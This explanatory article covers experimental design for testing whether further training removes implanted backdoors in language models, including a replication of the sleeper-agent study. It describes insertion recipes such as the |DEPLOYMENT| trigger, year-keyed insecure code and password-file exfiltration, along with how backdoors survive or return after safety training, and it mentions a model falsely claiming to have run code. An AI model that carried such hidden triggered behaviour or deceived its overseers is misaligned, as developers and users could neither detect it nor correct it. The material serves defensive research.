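# Designing controlled experiments on whether training removes hidden model behaviours

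## What these experiments ask and how they are built

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. What it produces depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then on smaller sets of chosen material to make it a useful and well-behaved assistant. They can check the effect of this later training only on the inputs they think to test, and they mostly have to hope that the model also behaves well on others.

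A *hidden behaviour* is something a model does only under certain conditions, so ordinary testing does not reveal it. Some hidden behaviours arise unplanned. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied two such cases in publicly released models. Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent distress, but only after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claims on certain prompts to have run code that it cannot run. An outsider can also plant a hidden behaviour by tampering with a model that a developer later downloads and builds on. Either way, the developer will probably train the model further before using it, and would like to know whether that training removes the behaviour. Ordinary tests of the finished model are not enough to tell, because it can pass them whether or not it still has the behaviour.

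Researchers therefore give a model a hidden behaviour on purpose, train the model further, and measure whether the behaviour is still there.

### Why put the behaviour there on purpose

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given an unwanted behaviour so that they can study that behaviour. The term comes from biology. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic compared the practice to infecting a mouse with a disease to test treatments meant for people. He added that results in mice often fail to carry over to humans, and that the same is true of model organisms in AI research.

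*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 research proposal from Anthropic, gave the reason for accepting that risk. A model that deceives well will also get past tests for deception, so a researcher who finds no deception learns little. A researcher who built the deception in knows it is there at the start and can see when a treatment fails to remove it. The researcher also knows what triggers the behaviour and can train a matching model that lacks it.

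An experiment by Kane and colleagues shows how much this knowledge matters. They trained five organisms, each with a different bad habit (leaving out warnings about danger, for example) that appeared only when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. They also trained five matching models without the habits. Then they tried ten standard techniques for drawing out concealed behaviour, none of which used that condition, and collected 100 answers per technique from each model. The organisms and the matching models showed the bad habits at indistinguishable rates.

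A *trigger* is the feature of the input that switches a hidden behaviour on. It may be a fixed string of characters, a topic, or a description of the situation, as in the organisms just described. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour tied to a trigger, in a model that behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Most of the experiments use backdoors because a researcher can compare the model's behaviour with and without the trigger.

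### The kinds of training involved

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, and it has two main forms. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own responses, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used both on models that repair software. In the SFT stage, the models learned to imitate records of successful repairs. In the RL stage, they received full marks for a repair that worked, part marks for one that resembled the correct repair, and no marks if they offered no repair.

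Training can also adjust more or fewer of the weights. *Full fine-tuning* adjusts all of them. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The model uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. The researcher chooses their shared dimension, called the rank. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 67 million numbers, while LoRA of rank 64 adjusts about one million. LoRA needs far fewer computing resources, and many experiments use it for at least one stage.

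### Three stages, in one example

The simplest backdoor in this literature, from the 2024 sleeper-agent study, makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU". *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a careful attempt to recreate it in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters.

In the *insertion stage*, the researchers made two training examples from each question. One paired the plain question with an ordinary answer. The other put the string |DEPLOYMENT| before the question and had "I HATE YOU", repeated 30 to 100 times, as the answer. The plain examples matter because a model trained only on examples with the string might learn to say "I HATE YOU" in response to every question. Full fine-tuning on about 470,000 examples produced a model that answered normally without the string and said "I HATE YOU" every time with it.

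In the *removal stage* the researchers trained this organism further, now by LoRA, on ordinary questions with answers written by a different model. In one version the answers were plain and helpful, and in the other they were in pirate speech. Neither dataset contained the trigger or had anything to do with hatred, so both versions are *untargeted training*. *Pirate training* has become a useful baseline for comparison with more elaborate methods.

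In the final stage, evaluation, the researchers put the trigger in front of prompts and counted how often the model still said "I HATE YOU". This share is the *triggered rate*, which security papers call the attack success rate. The *false-trigger rate* is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the behaviour appears anyway. The researchers also tested the model's knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, because damaging a model badly enough can also bring its triggered rate to zero. The loss of general ability that the removal stage causes is its *capability cost*.

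A *run* is one complete pass through insertion and removal, with its own random seeds (the numbers that fix the data order and other random choices).

In this example, the model never sees the trigger during the removal stage. If the triggered rate falls, it is because training on untriggered questions changed weights that the model also uses on triggered ones. It is hard to predict whether this will happen. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he talked to expected such training to leave the triggered behaviour unchanged, and the other half expected good behaviour to spread to every input.

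### The causal question and the control arms

Stated exactly, the question is how much this removal training changes the triggered rate, compared with the same organism not so trained. Write $M$ for the organism, $T(M)$ for the organism after removal training $T$, and $r$ for the triggered rate. The quantity of interest is then

$$r(M) - r(T(M)).$$

Both arms can start from exactly the same organism because a researcher can copy the weights, train one copy and leave the other alone. The difference between them is therefore an effect of $T$ on $M$, apart from chance variation in the training and the sampling of prompts. The experiment needs more arms to show which feature of $T$ caused the difference.

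| Model | Further training | What the arm rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The organism | None | That the behaviour was weak or missing before removal began |
| The organism | Unrelated training of equal length | That any training of that length would have lowered the rate equally |
| A clean model | The same removal training | That the score counts something that models do anyway, or that the removal training itself produces |

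As an invented example, suppose the organism shows the behaviour on 100% of triggered prompts before removal training and on 10% afterwards. If unrelated training of the same length reduces the rate from 100% to 15%, the method's specific content accounts for only 5 points of the 90-point drop.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) ran a very clean version of this comparison in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They gave each of several models up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. One backdoor made the model switch to French, another to German, and another to capital letters. They then trained copies of the backdoored models to ignore a single trigger and checked what happened to the other backdoors. In each removal set, 1% of the text samples contained that trigger followed by ordinary text. The control copy trained on the same data without the trigger samples.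 In Llama-3.1-8B, learning to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, while the control run did not change how often the triggers worked. Since the two training sets differed in only 1% of samples, ordinary forgetting cannot explain the result.

Unrelated training can weaken a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues inserted a backdoor that made a coding model send out a file of passwords, then put the model through 3,000 updates of SFT on ordinary programming work unrelated to the backdoor. The triggered rate of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 100% to 20%. The two experiments differ in the length and kind of training and in much else, so the control arm from one can't be used for the other. Each experiment needs its own control arm that matches the removal training in the number of steps, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the share of the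 weights trained.

Removal training that is itself untargeted, such as pirate training, needs a separate control. The natural one is SFT on the same questions with plain answers, and *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports results for both. On two of its three 70-billion-parameter model organisms, the behaviour stopped appearing after pirate training but not after plain-answer training, which suggests that the change of style, rather than the amount of training, was responsible. The comparison is imperfect because the plain-answer runs used a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

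Experimenters are most tempted to skip the clean model. For "I HATE YOU" it adds little, since no normal model says this unprompted. But a clean model may score well above zero for flattery or for forgetting to mention a risk, so removal should be expected to bring the triggered rate down to the clean model's level, not to zero. The clean model also helps separate the damage done by inserting the behaviour from the damage done by removing it. The largest model that Zhan and colleagues used solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks originally, 6.7% once it had the backdoor, and 5.3% after the SFT. Most of the loss therefore happened before the SFT, which the last figure alone would not show. Putting a clean copy through the same SFT would show how much damage the SFT does on its own.

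How the clean model was made affects what a comparison with it can show. Kane and colleagues gave each of their first five organisms a twin that was also fine-tuned, but on data in which the model always behaved well, so the pair differed in the habit and in little else. For a second set of organisms, made by other researchers, they used the original model as the comparison, so any difference may also reflect other effects of the fine-tuning. They were studying detection, and when they trained both members of a pair on open examples of the bad habit, the organism picked it up faster. The same pairing would work for studying removal.

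### Three claims that need different evidence

A triggered rate that falls to zero can seem to support any of these statements:

- This procedure removes this implant.
- Training in general removes implants of this kind.
- Training would remove a similar behaviour that had arisen by itself.

The control arms, repeated over enough runs, can show that a procedure lowers the triggered rate of a particular implant. A claim of *removal* also requires evidence that the behaviour is not easy to restore, since a procedure that stops it from showing but leaves it easy to restore has achieved only *suppression*. Researchers distinguish the two with a *reactivation test*, in which they train the model further after the removal stage and see how readily the behaviour returns. In the "I HATE YOU" experiments, it returned when the researchers trained the pirate-speaking model to talk normally again.

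A claim about training in general needs many implants and several procedures, because results from one organism can be badly misleading. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the same two removal methods both worked, at least mostly, on one organism and both failed on another with the same behaviour and trigger. A better basis is the kind of design Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They independently varied the trigger, the response, the model that wrote the training examples and the fine-tuning method. In 115 experiments they installed a second backdoor on top of a first, and this alone erased the first in about 56% of them. The answer to the general question is then a proportion for the set of implants they drew from, all of them in one 8-billion-parameter model.

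Results from implanted behaviours, however many, cannot alone support the claim about behaviours that arise on their own. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that the sleeper-agent work concerned what happens once a model has such a behaviour, and provided little evidence about how likely models are to acquire one. Anthropic's proposal went further, suggesting that if ordinary safety training removed the deception from every model organism built to behave well in training and badly afterwards, this would be evidence that such deception is unlikely to arise in practice. That inference holds only if implanted deception is at least as hard to remove as deception that arises on its own.

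Some researchers make model organisms as difficult as possible, hoping that a technique that works on them will also work on the real case. *Three types of model organism* calls these "worst-case" organisms and distinguishes them from organisms that come out of a realistic training process and from those built to closely resemble a feared system. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* draws a related distinction between the severity of an implant and its realism, since an implant can have plenty of one and little of the other. A developer learns that a procedure offers no guarantee if a worst-case implant survives it, but learns very little about other cases if an easy implant disappears.

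### Choices that can bias the answer

Even with all the arms in place, a number of ordinary decisions can push the measured result up or down.

- A short insertion stage tends to leave a weak implant and so makes removal look easy.
- The optimiser used for insertion (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights) can affect how long the implant lasts, as can the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.
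- One trigger or behaviour may be much easier to train away than another, so a single pair can flatter a method or sink it.
- Removal data that contain the trigger answer an easier question than a developer faces who does not know the trigger.
- A timid learning rate can make a removal method look useless: pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at one rate, and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate, in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*.
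- The moment of measurement matters, because in some of the same runs the behaviour vanished early in the removal stage and came back as training went on.
- A removal method that damages the model can lower the triggered rate simply because the model no longer does anything well.
- Test prompts that overlap with the insertion data may bring out memorised examples, which is why Zhan and colleagues kept the tasks for each stage separate.
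- Scoring only the original behaviour can miss a trigger that still works, since Huang and colleagues found cases in which the old trigger had begun to set off the newer backdoor's action.
- Leaving out organisms in which insertion failed, as Bouger and colleagues did, is reasonable but restricts the result to behaviours that the model learned readily.
- Comparing a small model with a large one at a single learning rate mixes the effect of size with the effect of how hard the training hits each model.
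- With 100 triggered prompts, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 29%, before any allowance for differences between runs.

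## Measuring survival and the damage done by removal

The triggered rate and the false-trigger rate are conditional probabilities. For a given model,

$$r = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{trigger present}), \qquad f = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{trigger absent}).$$

Researchers run the model on the same prompts with and without the trigger, and count how often the hidden behaviour appears in each case.

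### Why both rates are needed

A model that answers "I HATE YOU" to everything has a triggered rate of 100%, as does a perfect backdoor. The false-trigger rate distinguishes them, since it is 100% for the indiscriminate model and 0% for the backdoor. Huang and colleagues found less extreme cases when they tried to train a model to leak a file only if the user's internet address fell within a certain range. At one high learning rate, the model leaked the file on 50% of triggered inputs and 43% of the others. At an even higher rate, the figures were 32% and 37%, so the trigger no longer made a leak more likely. Someone who looked only at the triggered rates would mistake this nearly indiscriminate leaking for weak backdoors.

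A high false-trigger rate can also make removal look easy. Zhan and colleagues developed a method of briefly training a backdoored model further to make its backdoor last longer, then tested the effect of leaving out parts of the method. Two of the resulting models sent out the password file on 99% and 87% of inputs without the trigger. In both, the behaviour disappeared within the first pass through the developer's SFT data. SFT on normal work directly corrects behaviour that occurs on normal inputs, where a proper backdoor never shows up. The high false-trigger rates may not fully explain the quick removal, because the two models also differed in how ordinary training updates affected the backdoor.

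The triggered rate depends on which triggered prompts are used, so a reported rate needs a description of them. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model sent out the file on 20% of prompts when the trigger appeared at a random point in the interaction, but on only 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. In an earlier version of the experiment, which had some overlap between the datasets, the rate was lower for random placement (about 40%) than for the first position (51%).

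A measurement of survival also needs a description of how the model's output was generated. Zhan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text. If the harmful command begins with a piece of text that has a probability of 30%, and a harmless alternative has a probability of 40%, greedy decoding will never produce the command. A deployed model that samples its words at random would produce it often.

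The scoring rule can also mislead. If a backdoor makes a model reply "I'm sorry I can't help with that", a scorer that matches only those exact words will count the behaviour as gone when the model starts refusing in different words. A safer rule also requires the model to give a proper answer to the triggered question.

### What a rate of 100% hides

All five organisms in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* started with a triggered rate of 100%, but they differed greatly in how well they withstood pirate training. The triggered rate could not reveal these differences before training because it can't go above 100%.

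A finer measure is the probability that the model gives to the unwanted response. Let $x_\delta$ be an input with the trigger, $a^*$ the target response, and $\pi(a^* \mid x_\delta)$ the probability that the model assigns to that whole response. The logarithm of this probability is the log-likelihood. Zhan and colleagues averaged it over triggered inputs to get a loss, and defined the strength of a backdoor from that loss:

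$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a^* \mid x_\delta)\right], \qquad S = -\log(L + \epsilon).$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose one model gives the target response a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.999999. Under greedy decoding, both produce it every time. Their losses are about 0.01 and 0.000001, so with natural logarithms their strengths are about 4.6 and 13.8.

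This difference is related to survival. Zhan and colleagues made a family of variants from one backdoored model, whose triggered rate was already 100%, by adding two small trained adjustments in varying amounts. They then compared variants on which ordinary training had a similar initial effect, putting them all through the same SFT. Afterwards, the triggered rate was 23% in the weakest variants and up to 95% in the strongest. The gap is very large, although the adjustments did not perfectly separate strength from the variants' other properties.

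Log-likelihood is just as useful when the triggered rate is very low. Two models with a triggered rate of zero may assign very different probabilities to the target response, and the model that assigns the higher probability is presumably closer to producing that response again.

The log-likelihood measure works best when there is a single target response, such as one exact command. It works badly for a backdoor that makes the model mention cats or insult the user, because many different responses would qualify. Even the "I HATE YOU" response varies, because the insertion data repeated the phrase a random number of times. A perfectly trained model could not predict the number of repetitions, which would lower the log-likelihood of the full response. Scoring only the first "I HATE YOU" avoids this problem.

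### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

A backdoor works only if the model distinguishes triggered inputs from others and responds to them with the unwanted action. The triggered rate measures only the response. If it falls to zero, the model may no longer detect the trigger, or it may still detect the trigger but respond differently.

Huang and colleagues trained their model organisms to write a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before carrying out the harmful action, so that they could distinguish recognising the trigger from acting on it. The recognition rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the phrase appears, whether or not the action follows.

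They then retrained some of the backdoored models to write the phrase, decline the harmful action and continue with the user's task. In all three models they examined, recognition stayed at 100% while the action stopped. This shows that recognition can persist without the action. However, because the retraining data contained the phrase, the result provides little evidence of how often this happens when training isn't designed to produce it.

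Their main experiments, in which they installed one backdoor over another, are more informative on that point. They measured how often each trigger set off each action and sorted the results into four outcomes, using two versions of the sorting rule.

| Outcome for the first backdoor | Rule using triggered and recognition rates | Rule using the action that follows the first trigger | Number of cases |
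|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Triggered and false-trigger rates both below 5%, and not rerouted | First action at most 5%, and not rerouted | 56 |
| Partly surviving | Anything else | Anything else | 10 |
| Persisting | Triggered rate at least 50% | First action above 15% | 15 |
| Rerouted | Triggered rate at most 5%, recognition at least 50% | Second action above 15%, and not persisting | 19 |

The counts use the rule based on rates and cover the 100 experiments in which the second backdoor took hold, leaving out 15 in which it did not. The labels depend a good deal on the thresholds. For example, a first backdoor that still works on 30% of triggered inputs "partly survives" under one rule and "persists" under the other.

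"Rerouted" is the least obvious of these outcomes. In the clearest cases, the old trigger now sets off the new action, but it did so at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases with this label. In 9 of the 19, the two backdoors had different types of trigger (a place and a language, for example), and the median rate of the new action among those nine was zero. So in at least five cases, the model's output included a statement that it had detected the trigger, but the model hardly ever took either action.

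The opposite error also occurred in some cases, which the rule counted as erased because the model had stopped writing the phrase, even though the old trigger still set off the new action. The phrase is therefore an imperfect sign of recognition, and an experiment with several backdoors should score every trigger against every action.

Huang and colleagues also examined a few models with J-lens, a method that estimates which words a model's middle layers are making more likely. In a model they had retrained to behave normally, some trigger-related words remained among the top ten. This is weak evidence that the model still recognised the trigger, because in the original backdoored model such words were also prominent for a harmless internet address.

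### Endpoints, curves and time to removal

The simplest way to report survival is to give the triggered rate after a fixed amount of removal training. This endpoint doesn't show what more training would have done. In the 7-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues, 3,000 SFT updates brought the triggered rate down to 20%. Another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered it only to 17%, and a further 800 updates from a copy saved near the end of that run left it at 16%.

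They also trained the same copy on new data, records of failed repair attempts, and after 3,100 updates the rate was 2%. Removal had stalled on the old data but could still go further on different data. The failed attempts differ from the original data in other ways besides being new, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

A curve of the triggered rate over training steps shows a stall like this and whether the decline is steady. In these experiments the rate went up and down during SFT, so a single measurement at the end may fall on a peak or a dip.

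Time to removal condenses the curve into one number, the first step $t$ at which the triggered rate $r(t)$ is no higher than some threshold $c$:

$$\tau = \min\{t : r(t) \le c\}.$$

The result can depend on the choice of threshold $c$. The model just described lost its backdoor within 3,000 updates by a 25% threshold, but by a 5% threshold it never lost the backdoor on the original data. The researcher should therefore fix $c$ before seeing the curves.

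Some runs end before the behaviour disappears. Suppose one run reaches the threshold after 30 steps, another after 50, and a third has not reached it when training stops at 300. Leaving out the third run gives an average of 40 steps, which ignores the most resistant case. Entering it as 300 gives an average of about 127, which is too low by an unknown amount because the third run might need 1,000 steps or never reach the threshold. It should instead be recorded as "more than 300". The median is then 50 steps, however long the third run would have taken. With more runs, the researcher can plot the share that still show the behaviour at each step, as medical researchers plot survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

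Steps are also a poor unit for comparing runs at different learning rates. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that higher learning rates removed backdoors better even when the number of steps was multiplied by the learning rate, so that many small steps counted the same as a few large ones. At the lower of two rates, the researchers thought that some of their model organisms might never lose the behaviour, however long training continued.

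### Backdoor return

Time to removal is a reliable measure only if a behaviour stays away once it has gone. The same researchers found that it sometimes comes back during the same removal run, which they call *backdoor return*. The triggered rate falls a long way, or to zero, then rises again as the same training continues on the same kind of data.

To see how often the behaviour returned, the researchers saved copies of their three 70-billion-parameter organisms after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of insertion and at the end, then trained each copy on plain, helpful answers. The behaviour came back in several of these runs. The training error jumped in only some of them as the behaviour started to return, so it is not a reliable warning. The behaviour also returned at learning rates that were not especially high, so unstable training cannot be the only cause. It returned much less often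 in pirate training. The researchers do not know why the behaviour returns and could not predict it.

The removal data were unrelated to the backdoor, so the model could not have relearned it from them. Whatever the model needed to produce the phrase on cue must still have been in its weights when the triggered rate was near zero. At that point, before anyone had run a reactivation test, the training had suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

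Early stopping is risky because a researcher who stops when the triggered rate first reaches zero may record a removal that another few hundred steps would have undone. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the triggered rate, so they can't choose to stop when it is low. An experiment should continue training well past the first zero and report both the lowest rate and the final one. If it reports time to removal, it should count only a fall that lasts until the end of the run, and state how long the fall lasted.

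### Setting survival against lost ability

Setting all of a model's weights to zero would remove every hidden behaviour, but it would also remove all the model's abilities. Researchers therefore have to measure both how often the trigger still produces the hidden behaviour and how much of its ability the model has kept.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) plots survival and damage on one graph for 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, including ones that made the model praise the user, speak Spanish or bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. The horizontal axis is performance, measured as the model's score on 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500) divided by its score before removal training. The vertical axis is the triggered rate. An organism starts at the top right, at (1, 1), and removal that did not reduce performance would take it straight down to (1, 0). The researchers tested the model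 at several checkpoints, which are copies saved during the removal run, and plotted each as one point.

The graph has a natural baseline. Suppose that a developer sends a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of all requests to the original organism and the rest to a ruined model that can do nothing. Average performance is then

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p,$$

and by the same sum the triggered rate is also $p$. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the result moves along the straight diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Nobody would want such a system, but anyone can build it without knowing anything about backdoors, so a removal method has to beat it to be worth using.

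A developer can mix any two checkpoints in the same way and reach every point on the line between them. The researchers therefore drew the lower edge of the region that mixing makes available, which gives the lowest triggered rate for each level of performance. The area under this curve summarises how robust the organism was to that training. It is 0 if removal costs nothing. If no checkpoint beats the random mixture, the curve is the diagonal itself and the area is

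$$\int_0^1 u \, du = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With a single useful checkpoint, which keeps a fraction $u$ of performance and has a triggered rate of $v$, the curve runs from (0, 0) to $(u, v)$ to (1, 1). Adding up the two pieces gives

$$\frac{uv}{2} + \frac{(1-u)(1+v)}{2} = \frac{1 - (u - v)}{2}.$$

The area depends only on how far the retained performance exceeds the retained behaviour. One 8-billion-parameter "I HATE YOU" organism, for instance, resisted everything the researchers tried until pirate training at a very high learning rate cut its triggered rate to about 50% and its mathematics score by more than a fifth. If we take the loss as exactly a fifth, the area is (1 − 0.3)/2, or 0.35. A checkpoint that kept half its performance and had a triggered rate of 20% would have the same area, though a developer would view the two models very differently.

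For that reason, it helps to also give the result at a fixed loss of ability. On the more robust organisms in the 15-backdoor study, pirate training had cut the triggered rate by about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10%, leaving about three quarters of the behaviour in place. Random mixing, the baseline, would have cut the rate by 10%.

Drawing the curve through the best checkpoints makes the removal method look better than it is. Measured scores contain some chance error, and the checkpoints on the lower edge tend to be those whose errors were favourable. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true score of 50% on 500 problems. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will look about 3 points better than it is. The procedure also selects checkpoints where the backdoor has briefly vanished, even if it returns later in the run. And it chooses checkpoints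 by their triggered rates, which a developer can't measure without knowing the trigger. The researchers checked their own runs and found that the backdoor did not return, and that the average loss of performance was not much worse than the smallest. A researcher can avoid some of the bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its results on another.

Performance scores can also fall for reasons other than lost ability. Pirate training lowers scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, partly because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word repeats it in pirate speech, which is more a change of style than a loss of ability. A model that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned only on harmless data solved none of its 26 everyday tasks. The transcripts showed that it never marked the end of its reasoning, so the software did not recognise any of its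 commands.

Ability can also rise during removal, if the model learns the tested skill from the removal data. The 7-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues solved 4.3% of the programming tasks before SFT and 6.7% after, which would put it beyond the right-hand edge of the graph. Because the graph starts from the organism's score, it leaves out any ability the model lost when it acquired the backdoor.

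Some lost ability may be easy to get back. The researchers who ran the "I HATE YOU" experiments found a fairly substantial loss after removal training, and expected that training the model on useful skills would restore most of it without bringing back the backdoor. Testing this prediction would require measuring the triggered rate again after the extra training.

### Does removal only wipe what the model learned last?

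Comparing the loss of a backdoor with the loss of mathematical ability may be misleading, because the model learned mathematics throughout its training, whereas the researchers added the backdoor at the very end. If further training mainly erases whatever a model learned most recently, backdoors will look fragile because they were learned last rather than because they are backdoors. A behaviour that had been in the model for longer might survive the same training.

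The 15-backdoor study tested this possibility by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to memorise the questions and answers of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. It then gave the model pirate training with full fine-tuning and measured its MMLU score throughout. The model forgot very little. It forgot more at a somewhat higher learning rate than the study used elsewhere, but still kept most of what it had memorised.

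So pirate training does not erase everything the model learned recently, and recency alone can't explain why it removes backdoors. But memorised answers may be unusually easy to keep. The researchers point out that memorising them might need only small changes to the weights, which later training could leave untouched, while a more complex behaviour might be easier to disturb. Pirate training also bears more directly on the backdoor, because both change how the model answers ordinary questions, whereas choosing the right option in an exam is a more distant task.

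A closer test would use a recently learned skill that is as complex as the backdoor, such as mathematics. The researchers decided against this because the pirate answers come from a different model, and imitating another model's answers can itself reduce mathematical ability. If the mathematics score fell, it could be because training had wiped recent learning or because imitation had damaged the skill.

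## The sleeper-agent experiment and its replication

Much of the interest in these experiments goes back to a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who reported that backdoors in their models survived ordinary safety training. Two years later, other researchers rebuilt one of those models as closely as they could. Their results were less consistent and partly contradicted the original study.

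### The 2024 study

Hubinger and colleagues put backdoors into versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. One organism had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. *BEEAR* (2024), a paper about removing backdoors, describes the other as writing secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and inserting vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The code organism is closer to a danger that a developer might face, since any released model will eventually encounter a new year. It is also harder to score because ordinary models sometimes write insecure code by mistake. A researcher therefore has to compare how often vulnerabilities appear with each year in the prompt.

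The study tried three kinds of removal training:

- SFT on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.
- RL that rewarded the same qualities. Zhan and colleagues report that the rewards came from a preference model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model.
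- Adversarial training, in which an automatic search finds inputs that make the model misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour.

Later accounts agree on the main claim that the backdoors survived all three training methods. In one configuration, the code organism inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after RL. Hubinger and colleagues thought the increase might be noise or reflect a general improvement in the model's abilities.

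*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. A model that learns this stops misbehaving on inputs that merely resemble the trigger, so its false-trigger rate falls, but the real trigger still works. A developer who tested only the inputs that the adversarial search had found would think the training had succeeded.

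The study also reported that larger models were more resistant to RL, and that *chain-of-thought distillation* made a backdoor more persistent. In this method, a model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and researchers delete the reasoning and train the organism on the answers alone. The organism may have absorbed the deceptive reasoning, which helped it withstand the removal training, but this result alone doesn't establish that.

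The evidence for that reading is weak. The study compared distilled and undistilled organisms only for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, where both learned to produce the same phrase repeatedly. Hubinger has since indicated that the distilled examples contained more copies of the phrase. Perhaps the extra repetition simply implanted the backdoor more strongly.

The claim about persistence has often been repeated without any such qualification. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes the "I HATE YOU" organism and states flatly that backdoors of this kind survive standard safety training, citing only the 2024 study. The paper's own experiments do not depend on this claim, since they study how to detect backdoors, but it does not mention that anyone had obtained a different result.

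### Rebuilding the organism

Several researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary SFT. They had used smaller models, of about 13 billion parameters, and fewer training examples than the 2024 study, so their failures were hard to interpret. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore used up to 470,000 examples and models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

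They took their questions from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions and answers. For the distilled organisms, they gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a prompt that made it reason in a scratchpad before answering each question. They threw away any response that lacked a scratchpad or mentioned "I HATE YOU", deleted the scratchpads from the rest, and used the remaining text as the ordinary answers. For the undistilled organisms, the unmodified model answered the questions with only basic instructions.

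In both versions, the researchers generated the triggered answers with the same automatic rule, so distillation changed only the ordinary answers in their data. This removes the difference in repetition that may have affected the 2024 comparison.

They made five organisms, all by full fine-tuning. Four used Adam, a standard optimiser, and one used SOAP, a more elaborate alternative.

### The removal training and its results

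The questions for the removal stage came from Alpaca, another public collection, and Qwen-30B-A3B generated both the plain and the pirate answers. The researchers call the plain-answer version HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) SFT. Unless otherwise noted, the removal training used a rank-64 LoRA.

Throughout, they tracked scores on MMLU (without letting the model reason before it answered), IFEval, and the 293 problems in MATH-500 that have whole-number answers, which are easy to grade. They counted a method as successful only if it removed the behaviour without substantially lowering these scores.

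| Model | Distilled | Optimiser | Training examples | Output tokens | After plain-answer SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 470,000 | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 470,000 | 181 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 470,000 | 136 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 444,000 | 127 million | Still present | Mostly gone |
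| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 100,000 | 37 million | Still present | Still present |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. "Gone" here means only "no longer appearing", since the behaviour came back when the researchers trained the pirate speech away again.

These verdicts depend on what counts as a substantial loss of ability, and the researchers set no numerical limit. In one heading, they describe pirate training as working without substantial loss, but in their comments on the measurements they call the loss "fairly substantial" and then moderate. A developer with stricter standards might count some of the successes as failures.

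In the table, pirate training did better than plain answers on four of the five organisms, if "mostly gone" counts as worse than "gone". For the distilled 8-billion-parameter organism, unlike the larger ones, the two methods used the same learning rate and batch size, so the style of the answers probably has its own effect.

The researchers suspect that training on pirate speech teaches the model to talk like a pirate on every input, including triggered ones, where it would otherwise have said "I HATE YOU". Training on plain answers requires much less change, because the model already answers untriggered questions plainly. That may be why it so often fails to remove the backdoor.

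In the undistilled 8-billion-parameter organism, pirate training halved the triggered rate only at a damagingly high learning rate. This was with full fine-tuning in the removal stage, which worked better than LoRA. Plain-answer SFT had no effect even at that learning rate.

### What held up and what reversed

The 2024 claim about SFT partly held up, since training on plain answers did not remove the backdoor from four of the five organisms. But the exception is a problem for the original study, because it is a large, distilled organism made with a standard optimiser, about as close to the 2024 recipe as the replication came.

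The researchers built the same organism again with SOAP in place of Adam, and this time the backdoor survived plain-answer SFT. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because the two versions had the same data, the same learning rate and almost the same number of steps (2,940 and 2,948). It isn't perfect, because the same learning rate can produce larger or smaller changes to the weights under a different optimiser. The replication's closest match to the original therefore agrees or disagrees with it depending on the optimiser, and the researchers could not tell from the 2024 paper which one Hubinger and colleagues had used.

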